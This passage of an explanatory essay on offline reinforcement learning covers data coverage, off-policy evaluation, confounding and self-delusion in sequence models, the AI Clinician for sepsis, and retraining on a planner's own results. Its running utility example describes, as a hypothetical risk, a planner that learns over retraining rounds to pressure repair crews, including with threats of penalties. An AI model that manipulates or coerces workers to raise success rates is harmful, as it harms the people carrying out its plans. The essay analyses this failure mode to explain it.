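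$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C$$

for every policy, step, state and action. If some policy would order a new bearing for a dismantled pump in half of its jobs, but only one row in a thousand shows this, *C* is at least 500. If no row shows it, *C* is infinite and the guarantee disappears. This is a much stronger demand than return coverage, which only concerns how often the log reaches the requested return.

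Besides good coverage, the proofs require an assumption about the functions that training can choose from when it estimates values. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) distinguish two such assumptions. Under *realizability*, the set of functions contains the true optimal value function. Under *completeness*, a Bellman update of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set.

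If completeness holds and *C* is finite, the number of samples that standard methods need grows only polynomially with *C*, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the required precision and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. It doesn't depend on the number of possible states, which is valuable for a planner that reads free text, because it will hardly ever see the same request twice. But adding a single function to the set can break completeness, so a larger network does not necessarily bring developers closer to the guarantee.

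Foster and colleagues prove that realizability, though easier to satisfy, is not enough. They construct problems with two actions, two candidate functions and a *C* of at most 16, in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where *S* is the number of states. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe a pump's situation, there are $2^{60}$ states, so, ignoring a constant factor, every algorithm needs at least $2^{20}$ samples, or about a million. With 120 facts, the minimum is about a trillion. The difficulty comes from rows about states that no policy can reach. These rows don't help the learner choose actions, but they create misleading correlations that it can't distinguish from real ones.

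A log of real jobs contains only states that somebody reached. For logs of this kind, the number of samples needed in the worst case is at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}.$$

The amount of data needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with *C* or the effective horizon. Other researchers had already shown that a learner can succeed under the conditions of the first construction if it can start from the recorded states and try actions. In those problems, learning takes so much data because the learner cannot interact with the environment.

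An earlier paper, *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020), shows that the number of logged samples needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It studies problems where *d* numbers describe each situation and action, the value of every policy is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the log covers all *d* directions as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression finds the weights from a modest number of samples. For *H* decisions in a row, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples just to estimate how good a given policy is. With $d = 10$, $(d/2)^H$ is about 9.8 million for ten steps and 95 trillion for twenty.

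Errors can multiply as they pass backwards from step to step. The log can cover every direction and still leave out states that the policy would visit, which forces the regression to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the log is close to what the policy would produce, so the guarantee is strongest for the planner that departs least from the logged behavior.

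These are worst cases, and a utility's log may not be one of them. But experiments suggest that long horizons are a problem in practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on difficult tasks with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. Many stopped improving well below the best possible performance. They suspected that long horizons were the cause, and several ways of shortening the horizon made the methods benefit much more from additional data.

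A planner that writes a whole plan as one action already has a short horizon, since a pump repair may need only two plans. But it has many more actions to choose from. Five steps with ten options each give 50 individual options to learn about but 100,000 possible plans, so a log that covers the individual options well may contain only a tiny fraction of the plans.

### One stream of data, two learners

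The paired networks of Ostrovski and colleagues rule out the simplest version of the idea that bad data explains these results, because the active network in each pair learned to play from the same data on which the passive one failed. They call this the *tandem* experiment, after the bicycle on which two riders travel the same route but only the one in front steers. The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one whose movements controlled it developed adequate vision.

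The two networks started from different random parameters and learned 57 Atari video games with a form of Q-learning. In each of 200 rounds, the active network played for a million steps, and both networks trained on its recent play. After 100 million steps, their preferred moves differed in more than 75 per cent of the recorded situations, on average across the games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and the error grew during training.

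Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the experiment on a few representative games to find the cause.

| Change to the experiment | Result for the passive network |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active network's targets | The overestimation goes away, but it still fails in all but the easiest games |
| The active network makes more random moves | The gap narrows substantially |
| The game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | No substantial change |
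| The passive network trains on a larger store of past play | Its performance falls behind later, but still substantially |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| 10 to 20 per cent of its data comes from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | The gap disappears |

Bellman updates make the errors larger, but the passive network fails even when it is trained on the same targets as the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that it fails mainly because it is flexible and its data contain too few examples of the moves the active player avoided, so it overestimates some of them.

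In a harsher version, they copied a trained network, stopped the original from learning, and trained the copy on the original's continuing play. The copy started as a good player and learned from the play of an identical one, but it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. The same happened when they replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the recorded returns. The predictions for recorded moves became more accurate while the play collapsed. A utility that tested its planner only on how well it predicted the returns of old plans could miss such a failure completely.

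The result for ignored moves also matters for logs of plans. When a crew departs from a plan, the outcome varies more, but no new plan is added to the log. If the log instead records the steps taken, as in the previous section's comparison, the departure adds a new action. A utility that wants its log to cover a wider range of plans would need dispatchers who write more varied ones.

The passive networks were trained without pessimism or any other protection against gaps in the data, so the experiment probably overstates what a modern offline planner would lose. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without strong regularisation or similar help. They note that earlier researchers got strong offline results on these games, and suspect the data explains the difference, because those learners could use all 200 million recorded steps instead of a buffer of one million.

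### Language models trained on recorded text

Developers of language models can make a similar comparison between offline and online preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. Offline training uses a fixed set of judged responses, while in online training the model writes new responses during training and those are judged.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a clear advantage for online methods. Neither poor coverage nor poor quality of the offline data was enough to explain it. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good responses. This fits the tandem result, in which good predictions about recorded moves did not lead to good play. But the comparison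 is more than two years old, and later methods make better use of recorded text.

In *REGEN* (July 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues showed how much a model can learn from a log under favourable conditions. They first used online reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. This left a log of about 800,000 scored answers, which developers would normally throw away. They selected 140,000 of these, half successes and half failures, and trained a single general model on them offline.

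The method makes successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely, but it treats the two differently. A success counts in full. The method multiplies the effect of a failure by

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right\},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer *y* to question *x*, and $\mu$ is the probability that the specialist gave it at the time. The model therefore spends little effort on avoiding failures that it would hardly ever produce.

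For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one model to imitate the specialists' answers and another with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers and the specialists grade them token by token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | On-policy distillation | REGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
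| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.6 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 53.6 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| HumanEval (completing programs) | 55.5 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| MBPP (writing programs) | 65.3 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions, strict) | 49.7 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 64.3 |

REGEN performs nearly as well as distillation, which gives the model feedback on its own answers, and it processed about five times as many tokens per second. It trails by 3.5 points on following instructions. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to REGEN using one score per answer, while distillation grades every token.

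The choice of offline method mattered a good deal. Trained on the same balanced log, REGEN averaged 68.2 over the five tests, while Direct Preference Optimization, a common way of learning from recorded comparisons, averaged 62.6. A much simpler method, imitating only the successful answers in the original log, averaged 67.2, one point below REGEN.

A model trained with feedback on its own answers still had trouble with new situations. On HumanEval, both methods scored below the programming specialist's 66.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the training tasks required whole programs, while the test requires completions. In a further programming experiment, without duplicate answers in the training data, on-policy distillation made the model more accurate on its first try but less varied. The rate at which at least one of ten attempts on HumanEval was correct fell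 from 73.8 per cent before training to 67.6 per cent with on-policy distillation, but rose to 75.6 per cent with REGEN.

### Why the log was enough

Several features of this experiment favour the log. The specialists started from the same model as the 1.5-billion-parameter student, so their answers were never very far from what it might write. Every question in the selected data had both a correct and an incorrect answer, and the log stored how likely each answer was when the specialist wrote it. Most importantly, the scoring doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. A program that passes its tests will pass them whichever model wrote it, so there are no new responses, the kind of shift that no log of dispatchers can cover.

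A utility can come close to these conditions by having its planner only choose among a few standard plans for each job. There is then one decision per job, and there may be hundreds of rows for each plan. Wang and colleagues find that ordinary regression works in this case. Crews might still respond differently to a machine, but probably less so if dispatchers have used the same form of plan for years.

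It can be hard to predict whether a given log will help. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested learners that trained offline on recorded data and then continued learning online, either keeping or discarding that data. Keeping the data helped on one task and hurt on another. Ma and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the old data matches the new task, which the learner can't fully know in advance.

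### Judging a planner without running it

The utility would like to know whether a new planner is better than its dispatchers before any crew uses one of the planner's plans. *Off-policy evaluation* is an attempt to answer this from a log that other planners produced.

One approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new planner would have been likely to produce. If $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the new one, each episode's return gets the weight

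$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average is correct on average if the dispatchers sometimes chose each action the planner would choose and the utility knows how often they did, but its variance is a problem. Suppose that at each step the dispatchers ordered a replacement 20 per cent of the time and an inspection 80 per cent, and that the planner reverses these proportions. For one step, a replacement gets a weight of 4 and an inspection a weight of 0.25. Over ten steps, an episode of all replacements has a weight of about a million, and one of all inspections about one millionth. The average squared weight is 3.25 for one step and $3.25^{10} \approx 131{,}000$ for ten. By a common rule of thumb, a log of a million such episodes gives an estimate about as precise as one from eight episodes in which the planner's own plans were carried out.

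For text, every token adds another factor. Cai and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case in which the logarithms of these factors are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weight after *t* tokens is

$$e^{t\sigma^2} - 1.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.1, the variance of the product is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a two-page plan. To stabilise training, Cai and colleagues replace the product with the geometric mean of its factors, which has a small variance. This doesn't solve the evaluation problem, because an average weighted this way no longer estimates the planner's return.

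Another approach is to let the new planner act in a simulation built from the log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) proposes this for language models that carry out tasks over many turns. The agent chooses an action, a world model generates the next observation, and they alternate until the episode ends. Another network predicts the rewards. The world model generates each observation all at once, by gradually removing noise from a list of numbers that represents it, so that an early wrong word can't distort the rest. The agent's own probabilities also steer the simulation towards episodes that the agent would plausibly produce.

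They tested the simulation on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks in a text game, and online shopping. They made five versions of each agent, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the actions were random, and compared each method's ranking of the versions with their ranking in the real environment. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed. The simulation averaged 0.82 over six comparisons. Weighted importance sampling, the best of the older methods, averaged 0.48, and ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61. The importance-sampling methods did poorly even though they received the recorded agents' true probabilities, which developers often don't have. The ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

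The evidence is weaker than the average suggests. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. For one of the household agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Sorting versions of one agent by how randomly they act is also easier than choosing between two competent planners. Liu and colleagues point out that a good ranking doesn't make the estimated returns accurate, and that they did not test agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the log. The method also does not divide by the old agents' probabilities, which it treats as unknown, and this keeps the simulated episodes close to recorded ones. It could therefore be least reliable for a planner whose plans differ greatly from those of its dispatchers.

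None of the four tests has people carry out the plans. A simulation built from the utility's log would contain crews who respond to the planner as they once responded to dispatchers, so it couldn't show whether real crews trust a machine less. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers rank the candidates in simulation, then use a small number of real runs to test the best ones or those that are hardest to tell apart.

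A small trial would reveal a bad planner much sooner than it would show which of two good planners was better. In the log of vibrating pumps, plain replacement orders succeeded 60 per cent of the time, greasing orders 57 per cent and overhaul orders 36.5 per cent. At those rates, it would take about 35 jobs with each plan to separate replacement from overhaul by two standard errors, and about 2,150 with each to separate replacement from greasing.

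## Can a log show what a plan causes?

A log records how jobs went after each plan, which can differ from what the plan caused if dispatchers chose plans for reasons that also affected the results and aren't in the log. A bad plan can then look good, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

### Strong crews and bold plans

Suppose the water utility's dispatchers have two plans for a worn pump, a bold one that completes the repair in one shift and a cautious one that spreads it over two. Experienced dispatchers know which crews are strong and give them most of the bold plans. The log covers 1,000 jobs but doesn't record which crew did each one, so a planner trained on it has only the data in the last row of this table.

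| Crew | Successes with the bold plan | Successes with the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Weak | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

In the last row, the bold plan leads the cautious plan by 20 points, but it does 10 points worse among both strong crews and weak crews. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because four-fifths of the bold plans went to strong crews, which do well with either plan. Crew strength is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the recorded choice and its outcome.

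Like the days when the farmer's sprinkler happened to run, the jobs that got the bold plan are a selected group. The planner needs the success rate if every crew got the plan, which researchers on causality write with a *do*:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{bold}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{bold})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$$

The first line weights the two success rates by the crews that received the bold plan, and the second weights them by all the utility's crews. For the cautious plan, the same calculations give 0.50 and 0.65.

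A planner that maximises estimated value chooses the bold plan every time and succeeds in 55 per cent of jobs. The dispatchers succeeded in 60 per cent, and always using the cautious plan would have succeeded in 65 per cent. A model conditioned on success chooses the bold plan in 350/600, or 58 per cent, of jobs. From the log, its developers would expect a success rate of 61.7 per cent, but they would get 59.2 per cent, slightly below the dispatchers' rate. The guarantee that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate fails here because it holds only if the recorded rates are what the plans cause. Pessimism doesn't help either, because with 500 examples of each plan, subtracting two standard errors from each estimate still leaves the bold plan ahead, at about 66 per cent to 46 per cent.

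Confounding can also distort what a planner learns about influence. In the earlier log of 1,000 jobs, pressure raised the success rate, but the jobs with and without pressure were assumed to be equally difficult. If "bold" in the table above is changed to "pressuring", the table describes dispatchers who mostly pressured strong crews. A planner trained on that log would learn to pressure every crew, although pressure made every kind of crew do worse.

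### Why a learner's own trials are different

Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that a planner that tries plans itself can avoid this error. Their example is a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and who then scores if the goalkeeper is not healthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy half of the time. A coach whose data leave out the player's health sees that half of the close-range shots go in. If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would go in, because half of the players would not be healthy enough to score. Players who know their own health don't have this problem, because a healthy player near the goal scores with half of their shots whether or not the coach orders them.

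Schulte and Poupart also ask what would have happened if the players who held back near the goal had taken a shot. Those players held back because they were unhealthy, so they would never have scored. The corresponding success rates for the bold plan are 70 per cent in the jobs that got it, 55 per cent if all jobs got it, and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent if the jobs that got the cautious plan had got the bold one instead.

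A reward comes after an action and so can't cause it, which means any misleading link between them must come from a common cause. A learner that chooses its own actions does so based on what it observes, so it can take every such cause into account. For recorded actions, the policy that chose them and the policy in training must have the same observations, a condition Schulte and Poupart call *observation-equivalence*. Given those observations, the recorded frequencies then equal the effects of the actions.

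A closed log can meet this condition too. Schulte and Poupart give the example of the expert games on which the Go program AlphaGo first trained. Go players see the whole board, so the program could see everything about it that the experts saw. A utility's log would qualify if an earlier program had chosen the plans using only the fields that the new planner reads. Dispatchers who talk to crews on the phone observe more than those fields contain. Schulte and Poupart describe a similar gap in driving data recorded by drones, where drivers brake because of a tail light that the drone doesn't capture.

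Live training isn't always enough either. Suppose an online planner writes every plan, but a supervisor replaces the bold ones when the crew is weak. If the log records only the steps that crews took, the bold repairs again come mostly from strong crews. Recording every proposed plan, including those the supervisor replaced, keeps the comparison sound, but it then measures the effect of proposing a plan rather than carrying it out. Even from its own trials, a planner can't learn whether a particular failed job would have succeeded under the other plan. Schulte and Poupart show that answering such questions, which take the actual outcome into account, requires a causal model as well as the data.

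### Self-delusion in sequence models

A hidden cause can also mislead a model after it has made a choice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

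The model then has to choose a box itself. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model gives each a probability of one half and picks, say, box 1. In every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the model predicts with certainty that the prize is there. It would have done the same after picking box 2. The true probability is one half, because a random pick doesn't depend on where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

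Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, *a* the choice and *o* the content of the box. The two ways of updating the probability of each location are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second omits $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence about $\theta$ that the choice would provide if the expert had made it. Each location therefore still has a probability of one half before the box is opened, and so does finding the prize.

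The error does more harm when choices are repeated. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. Suppose a model starts by giving each arm an equal chance of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. With the first formula, arm 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each other arm 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the loss. With the second, it falls to 0.25/3.25, or 0.08. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, a model using the first formula pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times and never tried the best arm.

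A planner that writes text is exposed to this within a single page. A dispatcher who writes "fit the spare bearing" has usually checked that there is a spare. A planner may write the same words without any such knowledge, and then schedule the rest of the job as if the spare were in the van. Requesting a return can have a similar effect, since Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action too. In the log of bold and cautious plans, strong crews account for 410 of the 600 successes. A model asked for a success therefore writes as though the crew were strong with a probability of 68 per cent, when only half of the crews are. (Returns earned by luck mislead such a model in much the same way.)

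The problem disappears if the model observes what the expert knew, because the expert's choice then carries no further information. Ortega and colleagues add that observations often reveal the hidden facts indirectly, in which case the error should be negligible. For example, if a request listed the crew, the parts in the van and the pump's history, few hidden facts would remain for a planner to be deluded about.

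Otherwise the model has to learn to treat its actions as interventions, which is difficult with a closed log. In the training that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model picks its own action and continues from there, while an expert states what they would have done. The training then scores the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This needs an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. If the model opens a different box from the recorded one, the log doesn't show what the expert would have done next. Switching to another record that begins with the model's choice doesn't work, because the prize may have been in a different box that time. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a log with every possible sequence would not solve this, and they leave it as an open problem. Shao has since developed a method for imitating experts who knew more than the log records,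 but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the hidden causes.

### Doses for sepsis

Sepsis treatment in intensive care is a real example of these difficulties. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a system that recommends doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system learned from a log of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, an open database of admissions to intensive care units in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The system divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states.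 Komorowski and colleagues then looked for the doses with the highest expected ninety-day survival.

The researchers had to judge the system from patients whom human clinicians had treated. They estimated that the system's choices were, on average, reliably better than the clinicians'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the recommended ones. This finding has the same form as the last row of the crew table. If doctors departed from the usual doses mainly for patients who looked worse at the bedside than in their records, mortality would be lowest where the doses matched even if the recommended doses were no better.

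The AI Clinician's developers knew that evaluation was difficult, and three of them had worked with Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues on *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Criticism of the AI Clinician followed within months. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter and colleagues challenged its central claim and complained that such research had received relatively little oversight. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) names two general obstacles that also apply to a utility's log: limited coverage and a behaviour policy that differs from the one being evaluated. More recently, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that systems like the AI Clinician drift towards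 treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

A hidden cause may do more harm than these general complaints suggest. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained a medical version of the Decision Transformer on MIMIC-III. They then varied the patients' recorded lactate, a substance whose level rises in septic shock, and kept everything else the same. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, but the model reduced treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels and only partly restored it at the extremes. Ren and Liao attribute this to palliative care. When doctors and families stop trying to prolong a patient's life, doses fall even though lactate may be very high, and the records don't label that decision.

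The same model had scored better than Ren and Liao's alternative on the standard tests. It predicted clinicians' doses more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and had a slightly higher estimated value. The alternative, which doesn't take past doses as input and gives common choices less weight in training, increased treatment steadily with lactate. This doesn't prove that the confounding is gone, because no weighting of recorded measurements can identify patients whose care had changed for unrecorded reasons. For the same reason, Ren and Liao could not directly check the palliative care explanation, which remains plausible. The test also creates patients with high lactate and otherwise unchanged readings, who may be rare in the log.

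New systems are still evaluated without testing their policies on live patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* estimates a higher value for its policy than for the clinicians', again for MIMIC-III patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports measures such as agreement with clinicians, which can't show that a policy improves on their decisions.

The AI Clinician did move closer to clinical use. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four British intensive care units to confirm that the software was robust and reliable. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), also an observational study, lists a planned enrolment of 64 participants, and the study's status was listed as unknown in June 2026. Without random assignment, neither design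 could establish whether the recommendations save lives.

The May 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, describes most of the evidence for such tools as retrospective and hypothesis-generating. It also reports that recent randomised trials found no difference in mortality between restrictive and liberal use of fluids. The trial results are a reason to doubt large gains estimated only from records, though tailoring doses to each patient could still help.

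### What would repair the log

The most direct remedy is to record what the person choosing the plan knew. If the utility adds crew strength to the log, its developers can compare the plans within each kind of crew and average over all crews, which gives the correct 55 and 65 per cent. They need this information for training even if the planner won't have it when it is used. The log must contain every important common cause of the choice of plan and the outcome, and each plan must appear with each kind of crew. If dispatchers had never given a weak crew the bold plan, the developers would have no 30 per cent figure to include in the average. Adjusting for something the plan changed, however, such as how hurried the crew felt, would remove part of the effect the utility wants to measure.

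Randomising some of the choices works even when nobody can say what the dispatchers know. For a share of jobs where either plan is acceptable, a coin toss picks the plan, and the log records which jobs were randomised and the odds. Crew strength then can't affect the choice on those jobs. With about 190 randomised jobs for each plan, the difference between 65 and 55 per cent would be two standard errors. The dispatchers can do this with their own plans before training begins, so the planner still receives no execution feedback. However, some crews get the worse plan, and the equivalent would be much harder to accept in intensive care. Randomising also wouldn't stop the planner from learning which kinds of influence work, and could give it better evidence about them.

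An *instrument* is a variable already in the log that can substitute for the coin toss. It must affect the choice, affect the outcome only through that choice, and have no common cause with the outcome. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing how many people want to fly, so the sales that follow those changes show the real effect of price.

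At the utility, the dispatchers' rota might serve. Suppose one dispatcher orders the bold plan for 70 per cent of jobs and another for 30 per cent, and the rota has nothing to do with the crews or pumps. In the example, 58 per cent of the first dispatcher's jobs succeed and 62 per cent of the second's. The estimated effect of the bold plan is

$$\frac{0.58 - 0.62}{0.70 - 0.30} = -0.10,$$

which is the true 10-point loss. This needs about 1,200 jobs from each dispatcher to separate the two success rates by two standard errors, and it needs a record of who was on shift. It also assumes that the dispatchers differ in nothing else that matters. If the first one also pressures crews, the calculation will attribute the effects of the pressure to the bold plan. And if the effect of the plan varied between jobs, the result would describe only the kind of job on which the dispatchers disagree.

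When none of this is possible, developers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, half of the jobs got each plan. Let *d* be the largest possible difference between a plan's success rate on the jobs that got it and the rate it would have had on the other jobs. The bold plan's true rate is then at least 0.70 − *d*/2, and the cautious plan's is at most 0.50 + *d*/2. The bold plan is sure to be better only if *d* is below 0.20. In the full table, *d* is 0.30, and the true rates are exactly at these limits, 0.55 for the bold plan and 0.65 for the cautious one. Such *sensitivity bounds* need no new columns, but someone who knows how dispatchers choose has to set the limit on *d*, because it can't be worked out from the log.

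*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes a related approach for cases where the usual assumption of no hidden confounders fails. It judges each action against a set of plausible models, using a weighted average of the worst and best results. Suppose the utility considers two models, one without confounding and one with *d* at 0.30. The bold plan succeeds in 70 per cent of jobs under the first model and 55 per cent under the second, while the cautious plan succeeds in 50 per cent and 65 per cent. A planner that considers only the worst case compares 55 with 50 and chooses the bold plan, even though that plan does worse for every crew.

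## What happens when the planner's own results enter the next log?

Logs rarely stay closed, because filling their gaps takes new data, and the planner's own jobs produce it without extra work. Adding those results and training again, called *log renewal*, corrects errors that a frozen planner would repeat. But it also brings back execution feedback, and over several rounds it can lead a planner that occasionally pressures crews to do so routinely.

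### Reopening the log

In the earlier example, crews trusted a machine less than a dispatcher and followed fewer of its orders to replace a bearing. Greasing would therefore have worked better, but the frozen planner kept ordering replacements. If the utility adds the planner's jobs to the log, the combined success rate for replacement orders falls below the rate for greasing after about 134 of the planner's replacement orders, and the next version of the planner switches to greasing.

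Gilbert and colleagues describe a range from training on a single batch of data to constant online updates. Between these is a framework called Collect & Infer, in which developers update the policy less often and use offline methods to learn as much as they can from the data gathered so far. A utility that retrains its planner every quarter is doing something similar. Each training run is offline because the log is complete before the run begins, but the series as a whole is not, since the spring planner learns from how crews carried out the winter planner's plans.

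Retraining also lets a system adapt to changes that it caused. Gilbert and colleagues describe a video site whose model uses celebrities in thumbnails to predict clicks. Once the site recommends videos on that basis, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails, and the predictions get worse until the site retrains. Crews might similarly learn to ignore the word "emergency". A frozen planner would keep using the word, while one retrained on the new log would drop it and, if threats of penalties still worked, use those instead. This could happen even if the planner did not aim to hurry anyone, because each round of training selects whatever has worked recently.

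### The Online Decision Transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built renewal into a return-conditioned model. Their model begins as a Decision Transformer trained on a closed log. The developers then fill a buffer with the log's highest-scoring episodes and repeat three steps:

1. The model acts for one episode, with a requested return of twice what an expert would get.
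2. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer, labelled with the return it actually achieved.
3. The model trains on the buffer.

The relabelling matters because the model seldom achieves the target it was given, and performance soon stopped improving without relabelling. The model also chooses its actions partly at random, so that it tries things the log doesn't contain.

After 200,000 steps of its own experience, the transformer had raised its total score on eight logs of simulated robots by about 50 points, to 605. Implicit Q-Learning, given the same amount of new experience, gained less than 6 points and finished at 598. More than half of the transformer's gain came from one hopper log, and it hardly improved on the half-cheetah.

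Renewal also changed how the model responded to requests. Before it, the hopper's return rose with the requested return up to a point. Afterwards, the hopper's return was about the same for almost any request, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have concentrated on a single policy. A dispatcher who asked such a planner for a modest return, hoping for an ordinary plan, might get the same plan as one who asked for the maximum.

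The method can fail when the original log is poor. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a task that requires one decision, choosing a number between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at 0, but the log contains only numbers near the two ends, where rewards are low. The online model never found the peak, while a standard method with a value function found it quickly. The value function estimates how the reward changes with the action, which gives a direction for improvement that a return-conditioned model lacks. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) also reports poor results when the Online Decision Transformer had no closed log to start from. Researchers still build on the method, as *OnDeFog* (2026) does for control when some observations fail to arrive.

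This limitation is partly useful in a planner. A return-conditioned model that updates its log with its own results mostly produces variations on what the log already contains, so it should be slow to produce new ways of influencing crews, though it can still make existing ones more common.

### One log, ten rounds

The log in the earlier example has 900 plain plans, half of them successful, and 100 pressuring plans, 80 of them successful. Suppose the utility trains a return-conditioned model on this log, always requests a success, and lets the model plan the next 1,000 jobs. The next log contains only those 1,000 jobs, including the failures.

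Each round multiplies the odds of a pressuring plan by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The odds start at 100 to 900, or 1/9, so after *n* rounds they are $1.6^n/9$.

| Rounds of training | Plans that pressure the crew | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the dispatchers) | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 4 | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% |

A value maximiser would pressure every crew after one round. Conditioning on success gets close to that in ten, though no single round looks drastic. In general, if *q*(*a*) is the success rate of plan *a* and $\beta$ is the dispatchers' policy, the policy after *n* rounds is

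$$\pi_n(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, q(a)^n,$$

so the plan with the highest success rate eventually crowds out the rest.

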